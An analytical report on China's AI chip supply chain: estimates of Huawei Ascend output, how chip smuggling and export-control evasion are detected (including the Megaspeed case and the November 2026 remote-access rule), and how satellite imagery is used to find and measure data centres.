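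For a while China relied on stockpiled memory to make AI chips. The United States announced its controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of the month. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sent seven million stacks to China between those dates. China had accumulated about 13 million stacks in all, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. A stockpile like this lets a country ship more chips than its own memory production could support. An analyst who measured only Chinese memory production would have predicted that chip output would collapse in 2025, but it grew.

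Engineers can identify imported parts through a teardown, in which they open a finished chip, photograph its layers under a microscope and compare the markings and structures with those of known manufacturers. TechInsights, a teardown firm, found dies from TSMC and older memory from Samsung and SK Hynix in Huawei's Ascend 910C, according to Particle News' *Teardowns find TSMC and Samsung parts in Huawei AI chips*. The two Korean companies said they had stopped selling to Huawei after the American restrictions of 2020. Their memory could still have reached Huawei indirectly. Patel and colleagues report that other Chinese customers bought Samsung's memory and passed it on.

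A teardown is hard evidence about one chip made on one date, but it can't show what share of all 910Cs contain TSMC dies or whether Huawei has since changed suppliers. To find out, an agency would need several samples from different months, but accelerators are much harder to buy than phones.

Suppliers' accounts cover more of the trade but are harder to interpret. Analysts suspect two distributors of Samsung memory of supplying restricted HBM to China. To estimate how much of it reached Huawei, Epoch AI treated the distributors' monthly revenue above its usual level as sales of smuggled memory, and assumed a price of $15 per gigabyte and an 80 percent share for Huawei. Epoch AI calls the result highly speculative. Memory has been scarce and prices have been rising, so a distributor's revenue could jump even if it shipped no more than usual.

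Packaging capacity is similarly hard to estimate. Besi, a leading maker of machines that bond dies together, reports its sales to China every quarter. China's share of Besi's sales rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter. The increase could mean Huawei is preparing to stack its processors, but it could also come from YMTC, a Chinese company that already uses the same bonding method for storage chips. EV Group, whose machines matter more to Huawei's stacking plans, is privately owned and publishes no accounts.

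Price increases may point to a shortage when there is no other evidence of one. In September 2026, Inc. Russia reported that Huawei had raised the price of its Ascend 950DT by 60 percent and blamed a shortage of components. The increase is consistent with a memory shortage, but a company whose customers have few alternatives can raise prices for other reasons.

### What Huawei made in 2025 and 2026

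Public estimates of Huawei's 2025 production differ by a factor of four. Officials and consultants have given figures, and IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* summarises a Bloomberg report of Huawei's plans.

| Source | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US officials, as cited by the House Select Committee on the CCP | No more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips | No figure |
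| Bloomberg's sources, via IEEE ComSoc | About 300,000 910Cs | 600,000 910Cs; up to 1.6 million dies for all Ascends |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 805,000 Ascends, of which 653,000 are 910Cs | 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs if all the memory is Chinese |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 800,000 Ascends | 1.5 million Ascends |

Patel and colleagues reject the officials' figure as far too low. The committee doesn't explain what the officials were counting. If they counted only chips with dies made in China, they would have left out the TSMC dies that Huawei depended on that year, which would explain much of the difference. This is a guess, and officials who run export controls also have an incentive to believe a low number.

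Huawei's rotating chairman, Wang Tao, said in September 2026 that customers had deployed more than 1,000 "super-nodes" of 910Cs, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). The standard super-node links 384 chips, so if all of them were that size, they would contain at least 384,000 910Cs, not counting any sold in other forms. That total fits the higher estimates better, but it relies on a claim by a company promoting its products, and some of the chips will date from 2026.

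The near-agreement between 800,000 and 805,000 is weaker confirmation than it appears, because Epoch AI takes several of its inputs from SemiAnalysis. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, by Barath Harithas, also draws on SemiAnalysis data but projects 1.9 million Ascends for 2024 and 2025 combined, while Patel and colleagues' figures for those years total 1.3 million. Bloomberg's number for the 910C is less than half of theirs, and nobody has publicly reconciled the two. Bloomberg's research arm described the reported plan to double production as unconfirmed, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*.

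The disagreement about 2026 is mostly over memory. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to run out of foreign high-bandwidth memory by the end of 2025 and to make fewer chips the next year. They considered the possibility of putting slower, cheaper memory beside the processor, but dismissed it as unsuitable for leading language models. Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million chips includes 750,000 of Huawei's new 950PR chip, which probably uses such memory. Huawei intends the 950PR for the first stage of answering a user, when the model reads the prompt and memory speed matters less.

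Another 430,000 chips in Epoch's estimate are 910Cs built with memory left over from the stockpile, and 80,000 use smuggled HBM. Only 240,000 depend on Chinese HBM. Patel and colleagues had predicted close to that number from that source, but they didn't expect Huawei to design around the shortage, much as American officials in 2022 hadn't expected Nvidia to design around the export rules.

A count of chips can also overstate a country's computing capacity, because some chips are less powerful than others. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 1.5 million chips are equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s, and Nvidia's 5.9 million chips to 23 million H100s. Huawei therefore produces less than 4 percent as much computing capacity as Nvidia. Bresnick's figure of less than 1 percent covers only Huawei's newest chips and compares them with the output of all its American competitors. Neither comparison accounts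 for Nvidia's better software, which probably makes the gap larger in practice.

Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has access to 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. If it does, memory will matter less, and analysts will need collectors to find out how much Huawei's individual chips are improving.

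### Three late discoveries

CSIS reports that SMIC began making 7-nanometre chips in July 2021. About two years later, in August 2023, Huawei released its Mate 60 Pro phone with a new SMIC processor. The phone made headlines, and many commentators took it as evidence that export controls had failed.

SMIC has since moved to an improved version of the process, and its phone chips are becoming harder to interpret. The chip in Huawei's 2026 phone, the Mate 90, stacks some of its circuits in two layers. Huawei claims that this raises transistors per square millimetre by 54 percent, counting both layers. An examiner who missed the second layer and divided the number of transistors by the chip's area would conclude that SMIC had made a large advance in lithography.

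In October 2024, researchers who examined an Ascend 910B, one of Huawei's AI accelerators, found that TSMC had made its main die, even though Huawei had been under American restrictions since 2020. The House Select Committee on the CCP says TSMC had by then made nearly three million of these dies for Sophgo, a Chinese design company that ordered them as its own and diverted them to Huawei. That many dies would be enough for more than a million two-die accelerators. Huawei said at the time that it had produced no chips through TSMC since the 2020 rules took effect, and Sophgo denied having any business relationship with Huawei.

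TSMC has since cut ties with other customers over similar concerns and could face a penalty of $1 billion. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use up its remaining foreign dies during 2026. Commerce tightened the rules for foundries in January 2025, but the committee says Chinese designers can still order some chips if the chips stay below a transistor limit and leave out HBM. Someone should keep buying and opening Chinese accelerators, preferably soon after each new one appears.

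The third discovery was a prototype Chinese EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed it early that year with help from former ASML engineers. The prototype produced EUV light but no commercially viable chips, and officials reportedly hoped for working chips between 2028 and 2030. NDTV Profit's *How The Extra Ultravoilet Lithographic Machine Became China's Project Manhattan?* retells the Reuters investigation.

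The public learned of it less than a year after completion, which is quick compared with the phone chip. There had been earlier clues. A CSIS paper from early 2025 quoted Taylor Ogan, an investor in Shenzhen, as saying that Huawei's new lithography laboratory was visible on Google Earth where there had once been nothing. A satellite photograph could confirm the building, but Reuters needed human sources to confirm the machine inside. Harithas had also mentioned a reported Huawei prototype, with volume production planned for 2027, a date that now looks much too early.

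By October 2026 Chinese companies were talking openly about their work on EUV lithography. Richard Yu, the head of Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China was developing EUV machines but gave no date, as the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). The company Landau Flint showed a prototype light source at a trade fair in Shanghai, and its staff estimated that series production was three to five years away, according to iXBT's *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026).

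One of the company's smaller models produces just over 15 watts of EUV light and has run for more than 100 hours. Commercial machines need hundreds of watts and have to run reliably for much longer. Power and running time are the right things to collect on, because a brief demonstration of a light source is little evidence that it could work in a factory. The lenses and mirrors are a separate problem. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, was still unconvinced in late October.

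Harithas argues that China will hide its yields and capacity, and that the United States may discover major advances one or two years late. The phone chip fits that prediction well, and the EUV prototype fits it less well. But these are the dates when the public found out. Intelligence services may have known about any of the three earlier and would have had good reason to keep quiet.

### What a rival could cut off

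A government can run the same analysis on its own suppliers to find out where a rival could do the most damage, as NSM-25 ordered for the AI supply chain. For each input, it needs to know how many suppliers there are, how long it would take to replace one, how much is in stock and whether the rival can interfere with the supply. If a chip plant holds two months' supply of a material and needs nine months to approve another source, a cut-off would stop production for seven months.

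An assessment limited to chip factories would have missed rare earths, the input that gave Beijing the most leverage. China can't withhold EUV machines or HBM from American companies, because it supplies neither, but in 2025 it restricted exports of rare-earth minerals and magnets. According to Patel and colleagues, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the US let Nvidia resume some chip sales to China to get those shipments restarted. Bresnick also believes the restrictions frightened the Trump administration into softening its technology policy.

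The factories are still very vulnerable because so few places make EUV machines, advanced processors and HBM. The House Select Committee on the CCP reports that TSMC's packaging lines are badly congested and that HBM remains scarce. With supply this tight, customers have little in reserve and nobody has the spare capacity to replace a damaged plant's output.

A rival could disrupt the supply chain with a blockade, sabotage or a cyberattack. In January 2025 Eindhoven University of Technology suspended all its activities after an intrusion, which CSIS calls a Chinese cyberattack without giving evidence. The university is a few miles from ASML's headquarters and has close ties to the company. It is a weak point regardless of who was responsible, though it would not appear on a list of ASML's parts suppliers.

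Companies are the obvious source for such an assessment, but they may not know who supplies their suppliers. They also have reason to exaggerate their weaknesses when seeking subsidies and to hide them from investors. Governments can check what companies say against inventory records and ask competing manufacturers how long a replacement would take.

Finding out what China intends requires foreign intelligence. Before Beijing cuts off a material, it would presumably check that Chinese factories can manage if other countries retaliate. Unusual stockpiling in China might therefore be a sign that a cutoff is coming. It might also mean that Chinese companies expect another round of American controls, as it did when they stockpiled memory chips in late 2024. An analyst could tell which only by learning what officials in Beijing had told the companies to prepare for.

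## Detecting evasion of export controls

Chinese AI developers have mostly trained their models on American chips. Of the notable models they had produced by early 2025, 22 have publicly known hardware, and only two of those were trained on Chinese chips, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Some of the American chips reached China before the controls, and others were weaker versions that Nvidia could legally sell there. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wants to know how the rest get through, how many there are and who handles them.

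### Five routes

Public records describe five ways around export controls. Some were legal at the time, so an investigator has to establish which one was used before deciding whether anyone committed an offence.

| Route | Legal position | What investigators look for | Innocent pattern that resembles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resale through a third country | Unlawful without a licence if the chips go on to China, even where the first sale was lawful | A buyer with nowhere to install the chips; freight papers that don't fit the cargo | A distributor holding stock for many small customers |
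| Front company | Unlawful if it hides a barred buyer; new companies and holding companies are lawful in themselves | Huge orders soon after registration; an undisclosed backer; directors who decide nothing | A newly funded startup with a hired company secretary |
| Foundry order under a false name | Unlawful if the chips are for a barred company | An obscure designer ordering large dies in volume with no product on sale | A chip startup keeping its first product secret |
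| Servicing restricted tools | Depends on the tool, the plant, the technician and the date | Parts or visits for machines that the plant isn't supposed to have | Repairs to an older production line in the same plant |
| Renting computing power abroad | Widely treated as lawful until November 2026; BIS now says some of it never was | Chinese companies using most of a foreign data centre | A Chinese retailer serving shoppers in Southeast Asia |

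Customs figures can be a misleading guide to resale. In the early 2020s Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of the most advanced American AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Smuggling through those countries would raise their imports, but so would building data centres there and renting them to Chinese companies, which also happened. Telling the two apart requires checking whether the chips are still in the data centres.

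CNAS describes front companies that range from small shell companies, which buy modest numbers of chips from resellers, to real cloud companies, which order in bulk from server makers and send part of the order on to China. The cloud companies are harder to catch because much of their business is genuine, and an inspector who visits one will find running machines and paying customers.

After it emerged that TSMC had made dies that ended up in Huawei's chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out customer checks for foundries and packaging companies. BIS now presumes that an advanced processor is a controlled data-centre chip unless the manufacturer can show otherwise, and Morrison Foerster reports that a rule of November 2026 left fewer ways to do so. Honest companies are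 affected too, because designers headquartered anywhere other than Taiwan or a group of mostly allied countries can no longer qualify as "authorized". Holland & Knight point out that these include Israeli firms.

Repairs leave many records, but an invoice for a spare part rarely proves that a restricted machine was repaired if the part also fits a permitted one. A technician's account of which machines were on the factory floor is much better evidence, though getting it usually requires a human source.

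Of the routes around export controls, lawyers disagree most about renting computing power. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recounts that BIS had previously advised that selling computing capacity was outside its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. In October 2023 BIS barred unlicensed exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but didn't say whether that covered chips whose computing power a Chinese company only rented. Many companies took this to mean that renting was allowed. An intelligence service monitoring these rentals therefore saw mostly business that appeared lawful, and found little evidence that prosecutors could use.

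### The CNAS estimate

In June 2025 CNAS estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

Nobody could count the smuggled chips directly, so the researchers used Monte Carlo simulation, running a model of the smugglers' business many times. They simulated the two kinds of front company separately. In each run, the computer picked a value for every unknown, such as the number of front companies and the size of their orders, from a range the researchers considered plausible, then combined those values into one possible total for the year. Half of the runs gave a total above the median of 140,000 chips.

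An example with invented numbers shows why the range is so wide. Eight front companies that each buy 20,000 chips and send on three-quarters of them would smuggle 120,000. Four companies that each buy 10,000 and send on a quarter would smuggle 10,000. Each lower guess is a half or a third of the higher one, but because the guesses are multiplied together, the total is a twelfth as large.

The researchers took their ranges from real cases where they could. Six news outlets had independently reported large-scale smuggling. One smuggler reportedly handled an order for servers containing 2,400 Nvidia H100s, worth $120 million, and another arranged a deal worth $103 million. The researchers also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Listings that gave the seller's stock averaged around 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for separate cards. From this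 the researchers inferred a total stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but they warned that the data were patchy and probably unreliable.

An estimate based on the listings could be too high or too low. Several brokers may advertise the same chips, and some sellers may have none, while a smuggler with one large customer has no reason to advertise. A Chinese startup founder separately guessed in 2024 that the country had more than 100,000 H100s. That guess covered all the H100s in China, while the listings covered only those for sale, so the apparent agreement between the two figures doesn't confirm either one.

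CNAS then compared the smuggled chips with the other AI chips China acquired that year, which were Huawei's Ascends and the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia could still sell there. It estimated that smuggled chips provided between 1 and 40 percent of the training capacity China added in 2024, with a median of 10 percent, and between 1 and 30 percent of the added capacity to run finished models, with a median of 6 percent. A second large uncertainty in these shares is the number of chips Huawei made, which is also disputed.

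Later estimates are less precise. In October 2025 the New York Times cited experts who thought smugglers had moved perhaps hundreds of thousands of chips into China, according to Tayyar's *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, an Arabic summary of the article. That estimate covers several years and may rest partly on the CNAS work. In November 2026 the US government said its criminal cases involved alleged smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors. The order for 2,400 H100s works out at $50,000 a chip, including servers. At that price, $2 billion would buy 40,000 chips. If the allegations are true, the bottom of the CNAS range looks too low for the whole period, though not necessarily for 2024 alone.

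Nvidia told the New York Times that there was no evidence that its chips had been smuggled to China through Megaspeed, a customer then under investigation. Nvidia has a great deal of revenue at stake, but the CNAS estimate may be biased too. It relies largely on press interviews with sellers of smuggled chips, who have good reason to exaggerate their stock. Better reporting would also raise the estimate even if smuggling hadn't increased.

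The 2024 figure is not a reliable guide to later years. CNAS expected smuggled chips to become more important in 2025 because the United States restricted the H20 that April. But Chinese companies could also legally rent better chips abroad, which gave them much less need to smuggle. Since January 2026, some buyers have also had the prospect of getting licensed H200s. Washington has now restricted renting, so some of that demand may return to smugglers. If smuggling rises in 2027, the cause could be that the new rule is succeeding in blocking rentals.

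### Criminal cases

In mid-November, after a week of press attention to Megaspeed, the Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department issued a joint statement describing the government's work on chip smuggling. By then, prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six investigations, according to The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026).

In one American case, a court unsealed an indictment on 19 March 2026 against three people, at least one of them a US citizen. Prosecutors accuse them of conspiring to divert American-assembled servers containing advanced AI technology to China, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The indictment alone does not prove this. When servers come from an American factory, prosecutors can at least demand the manufacturer's order papers and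 serial numbers, which is much harder when the records are in another country.

American authorities accuse a California man of smuggling more than $300 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips to China. He could go to prison for up to 20 years, according to *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* (Tom's Hardware).

Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so it has used fraud charges instead. In February 2025 it charged three people, and prosecutors said the following month that the case involved $390 million of server transactions. Monitorul de Galati's *Megaspeed, investigată de autoritățile americane pentru posibilul transfer ilegal de cipuri Nvidia* describes charges there over allegedly false statements to Super Micro Computer, an American server maker, about who was buying its equipment and where it would end up. To prove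 such a charge, a prosecutor needs the buyer's emails and order forms but doesn't have to trace any chips to China. American services that learn of a false declaration may therefore do better to tell the Singapore police than to wait until they can prove an export offence.

Prosecutors have good reason not to reveal what first exposed a smuggler. If it was an informant or an intercepted message, they could lose the source by publishing it. Outsiders therefore can't use the criminal cases to judge which kind of intelligence works best. They also can't estimate total smuggling from these cases, because nobody knows what fraction of smugglers get caught, and the careless ones are probably overrepresented.

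### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres. The US Commerce Department says it opened an investigation in 2024 after finding suspicious activity through its own monitoring for diversion. No charges against the company have been announced, and it denies wrongdoing.

Megaspeed grew out of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state-backed investors. It spent roughly $2 billion on Nvidia processors, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. Znews' *Người phụ nữ bí ẩn đang gây rắc rối cho Nvidia*, a Vietnamese account of the New York Times investigation, reports that trade records suggest most of the chips came from the American branch of a Chinese company that Washington had penalised for supplying China's military. The chips went to data centres in Malaysia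 and Indonesia that seemed to serve customers in China remotely.

Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026) reports from company filings that Megaspeed's assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, but that its 2024 cash-flow statement shows only $844,555 going into investments. Somebody else presumably financed most of the equipment, perhaps through leases, supplier credit or customers' advance payments, which are all ordinary ways to pay for a data centre. Investigators would still want to see the contracts, because whoever financed the chips may also have influenced where they went.

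Ownership matters because the October 2023 rule applied to companies based on where they and their ultimate parents have their headquarters. C4ADS, a Washington research organisation, found that Alice Huang, the businesswoman at the centre of the Nvidia spying allegation, became Megaspeed's controlling shareholder in March 2023, according to Știrile ProTV's *Compania Megaspeed susține că Alice Huang, aflată în centrul scandalului Nvidia*. Swiftdata, a Singapore company that now owns all of Megaspeed, was founded in the month BIS issued the rule. The change of ownership could have hidden Chinese control, or it could equally have been an honest company's attempt to comply. Nvidia said in 2025 that Megaspeed's owner had its headquarters outside China and that it had no Chinese shareholders.

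The filings do not reliably show who ran Megaspeed. They list two Singaporeans as the only officers of both firms, and according to press accounts, Huang stepped down as managing director in late 2023. Yet BIS agents and Singaporean officials interviewed her as Megaspeed's chief executive in June 2025. The company says she has held no post there since 2025.

The inspections were inconclusive as well. A BIS official visited Megaspeed's data centre in Malaysia in September 2024 and found Nvidia equipment still in its original boxes, according to Tayyar. American officials worried that the company might ship the boxes elsewhere after the visit, and suspected that some chips had already gone to China, but they had no conclusive proof. The equipment could have been left in boxes because the company planned to re-export it or because it was waiting for electrical work. An unannounced second visit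 a few weeks later would have helped to show which.

According to Mint's *What is Megaspeed?*, the company says that inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia found no evidence of illegal transfers. This is compatible with the American account, since officials can come away from an inspection suspicious without having found a violation.

In May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. Tom's Hardware, citing the New York Times, reports that a Malaysian subsidiary still received large shipments of Nvidia chips for another eight months. Nvidia says Commerce had given it permission to ship. If so, one part of the department was approving deliveries to a company that another part had been investigating. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip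 Controls Tighten* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell accused Commerce of delaying restrictions despite repeated warnings.

Alibaba, the Chinese internet company, is both a customer and a financial backer of Megaspeed. Buckley and Barnes report that Megaspeed may have helped a laboratory linked to the Chinese military through Alibaba, which would break American law if the help included Nvidia's restricted chips. Alibaba calls any suggestion that it provides services to the military groundless and says its cloud contracts forbid military use. To check these claims, an investigator would need to know which of Alibaba's customers used the machines, and Megaspeed itself may not have known that.

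In a separate spying allegation, US officials claim that Alice Huang, who had a personal relationship with Jensen Huang, passed information about him to Beijing. But US officials disagree about the evidence that Chinese intelligence recruited her, and Attorney General Todd Blanche has said that investigators have not reached a conclusion, according to MeriTalk. She has not responded to requests for comment, and China denies the allegation. Singapore's government denies press claims that it investigated her for links to Chinese intelligence.

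Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November 2026. Nvidia's board says it has no reason to believe that US national security was compromised, and it has begun an internal investigation, Mint reports. Even if foreign officials are right about the Ministry of State Security's chip campaign, Megaspeed may not have been part of it. Investigators would do better to start with the chips' serial numbers, because they could clear Alice Huang of spying and still find that chips had gone to China.

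### What the November 2026 rule makes it necessary to know

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. Sellers now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States if they know that it gives companies from China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes computing power above a set limit. The limit is a combined "total processing performance" of 12 million across all the chips, equivalent to 758 H100s or H200s, or 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s, according to National Law Review.

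That limit is low for a large data centre, but a good lab could still do useful work with that much computing. A cluster of 757 H100s would stay below the threshold, and if it worked as efficiently as DeepSeek's chips did, it could repeat the V3 training run of about 2.8 million chip-hours in about five months.

Before this rule, a chip seller mainly had to know its own customer, but now it must also know its customer's customers, including who owns or controls them. If a data centre refuses to provide enough information, BIS will presume the seller knew of a violation unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. The duty continues after delivery, because a data centre that later takes on enough Chinese business needs a licence of its own.

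However, no operator can see what a customer rents elsewhere. The threshold applies to one data centre, or to several that are linked and share work as one system. Someone may have to compare records from separate operators to notice that a single lab is behind several modest contracts. BIS could do this if it receives the records in a usable form and the customers give their real names.

BIS also has to know what the chips are used for. The licence requirement doesn't apply to "commercial recommender systems", the software that retailers and social media companies use to rank products or posts. A system that generates new content doesn't qualify. The same accelerators can run either kind of program, so someone has to check how they are used, but a data-centre operator may have promised its customers not to look at their work. National Law Review notes that the rule doesn't cover rentals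 inside the United States, because the chips never leave the country.

A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers diversion unusually likely. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. American companies are exempt in the first five countries if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports. In 2025, CNAS had asked for a much wider system in which sellers would notify BIS of every export, re-export and change of owner.

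*BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use. Inspectors could use mismatches between the two to decide which sites to visit first. For example, a site that reports importing 20,000 chips but uses only enough electricity for 5,000 may not have switched the rest on yet, or may no longer have them.

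The rule could also discourage companies from talking. BIS now says that the October 2023 rule already required a licence for chips exported to a data centre where a Chinese company used more than half the computing power. Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims about past rentals significant but contestable. WilmerHale doubt whether Congress has given BIS authority for everything in the rule, since BIS supported a bill to expand its powers over remote access and that bill has not become law.

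Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. An operator that describes its past customers honestly in its application may be admitting to a violation it didn't know it had committed. BIS invites companies to disclose violations voluntarily, but many will probably ask their lawyers first and say as little as possible. BIS would probably learn more if it offered not to penalise rentals that its earlier guidance had seemed to allow.

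### Inspections, location checks and informants

An on-site inspection lets officials compare serial numbers with sales records, and they don't have to examine every chip. If a tenth of the chips a company bought are missing and an inspector asks to see 30 chosen at random from the sales list, the chance that all 30 are present is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 percent. If only one chip in a hundred is missing, the chance rises to about 74 percent.

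That calculation assumes that the inspector chooses the chips and can reach them while the data centre is running. The result applies only to the day of the visit. The host government has to agree, and a company with a week's notice has time to prepare. Inspectors are also scarce. CNAS compares a BIS enforcement budget of about $55 million with the roughly $140 million that smugglers probably made from three reported cases.

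Location checks would cover the time between visits. CNAS recommends that chip designers add software so owners can prove a chip is not in China, and that BIS make regular proof a condition of an export licence. One method is to time the chip's response to a message from a trusted server. The chip signs its response with a secret key, which makes it hard for another machine to respond in its place.

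The timing works because no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 3,000 kilometres. The chip is therefore within 1,500 kilometres of the server and cannot be in China, because the nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is almost 2,000 kilometres away. A slow answer proves much less, because a congested network also causes delays.

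The checks have practical drawbacks. Chips already in use would need an update that their owners might refuse, and a chip cut off from the internet can't respond. A chip that doesn't respond could be in China, broken or on a secure network. Foreign customers may also object to reporting their equipment's location to an American company, and a flaw in the reporting software could let hackers in. The most serious limitation is that a chip in Malaysia rented all day to a company in Beijing would pass every test. Location checks are a good way to detect smuggling, but they would do almost nothing to enforce the new rule on remote access.

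An employee may know who the real customer is. CNAS wants Congress to offer rewards modelled on those of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, which gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalty. On a $200 million penalty, which CNAS thinks several of the 2024 cases could have justified, an informant would receive $20 million to $60 million. CNAS also proposes letting private individuals sue violators and keep part of the money. A bipartisan group of senators introduced a reward bill in April 2025.

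Rewards on that scale would attract people who would never approach an intelligence officer. They would also attract business rivals with a grudge and people who had only heard a rumour, and BIS would have to pay investigators to sort through their claims. Some participants in a scheme might delay reporting it until the likely penalty had grown. Informants in China would take a serious personal risk for a reward that could be years away. If the smuggler is a shell company with no assets that American courts can reach, there may never be any penalty money to share.

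## Finding and measuring large computing sites

Once a data centre has been found, an analyst can use satellite images of its cooling and power equipment to estimate the maximum number of chips inside. This estimate also gives a rough idea of how much computing the owner could put into training a model, and BIS could compare it with shipment records to look for missing chips.

### Finding the site

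The search often starts with written sources. Epoch AI, which keeps a public database of AI data centres, learns of sites from company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases, according to its *Methodology*. In *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a specialist in satellite imagery also mentions announcements of chip purchases. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's researchers searched images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land. They recognised the buildings there because they already knew an Amazon site in Indiana.

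Journalists sometimes report details about a computing site that satellite images cannot show, such as how its chips will be used. In September 2026, TechNode (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek was building a data centre in Inner Mongolia and planned to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips. The report's anonymous sources said DeepSeek would use the chips for inference (running finished models for users) and had no current plans to train models on them.

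In the United States, a data centre also normally needs an air-quality permit, because its backup diesel generators pollute the air. The application lists the number of generators and the power of each, and may include blueprints, but it doesn't always name the real owner. Meta, for example, operated as Wildcat LLC, according to *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* by Cleanview, a company that sells a tracker of such projects. In many other countries, analysts can't find the permits online.

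Seen from above, an AI data centre differs from a warehouse in having cooling units with large fans, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation. In China the substation is often indoors, but the cables still come out of the building. The architecture can be misleading. Huawei's largest data centre, in Guizhou province, looks like a European town, with a clock tower and an arched bridge. The Standard's *China goes rural with data centres in quest to power AI* reports that the site gives off a permanent low hum.

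Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), doubt that satellite images alone can distinguish AI data centres from other kinds. They suggest using infrared images to check whether a data centre is in use, because constant computing and cooling may keep its temperature nearly the same all day.

Epoch estimates that on 3 December 2026 its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Most of the sites are in the United States. Epoch acknowledges that the database could be missing many sites below 100 megawatts (MW), which together might hold significant computing capacity.

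### Measuring its power

Cooling is a good guide to power because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. Epoch's researchers count the cooling units, measure their fans and estimate each unit's capacity from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. They then calculate:

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

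IT power is the power used by the servers and network. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the whole site's maximum power divided by its IT power. Epoch normally assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else.

At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers saw seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow in a permit document implied almost exactly the same figure.

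Few sites can be checked this well. According to product specifications, a site's true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice Epoch's estimate. The estimates have so far fallen between 77 and 118 percent of the reference values Epoch could find, and it expects four in five of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. But Epoch adjusted its model using the same reference data, so the errors may be larger for unfamiliar types of site.

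Identifying the equipment correctly matters as much as measuring it. Epoch first calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin because its researchers had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. They caught the error because the figure was impossible for a building of that size, but they might not have noticed a mistake that added 40 percent. A standard Amazon building can hold tens of thousands of chips but has no obvious fans to count. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch publishes its method without explaining in detail how to analyse the images, which makes the image analysis harder for outsiders to check.

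Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows how analysts can combine several signs to track a site. Crews began clearing the land in October 2023. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the first building's opening to June 2025, when a satellite image showed the coloured streaks left by moving fans. In March 2026, water vapour was visible above some of that building's cooling towers, while a crane still stood over another building. By May, the other building had moving fans and cars parked in front. Three buildings were running by August, with an estimated 170 MW of IT power.

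Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that Epoch put the capacity of four buildings, including one that had not yet opened, at 286 MW. The site's substation can deliver 304 MW and its backup generators 230 MW. The three figures come from different kinds of evidence, and the highest is only about a third above the lowest.

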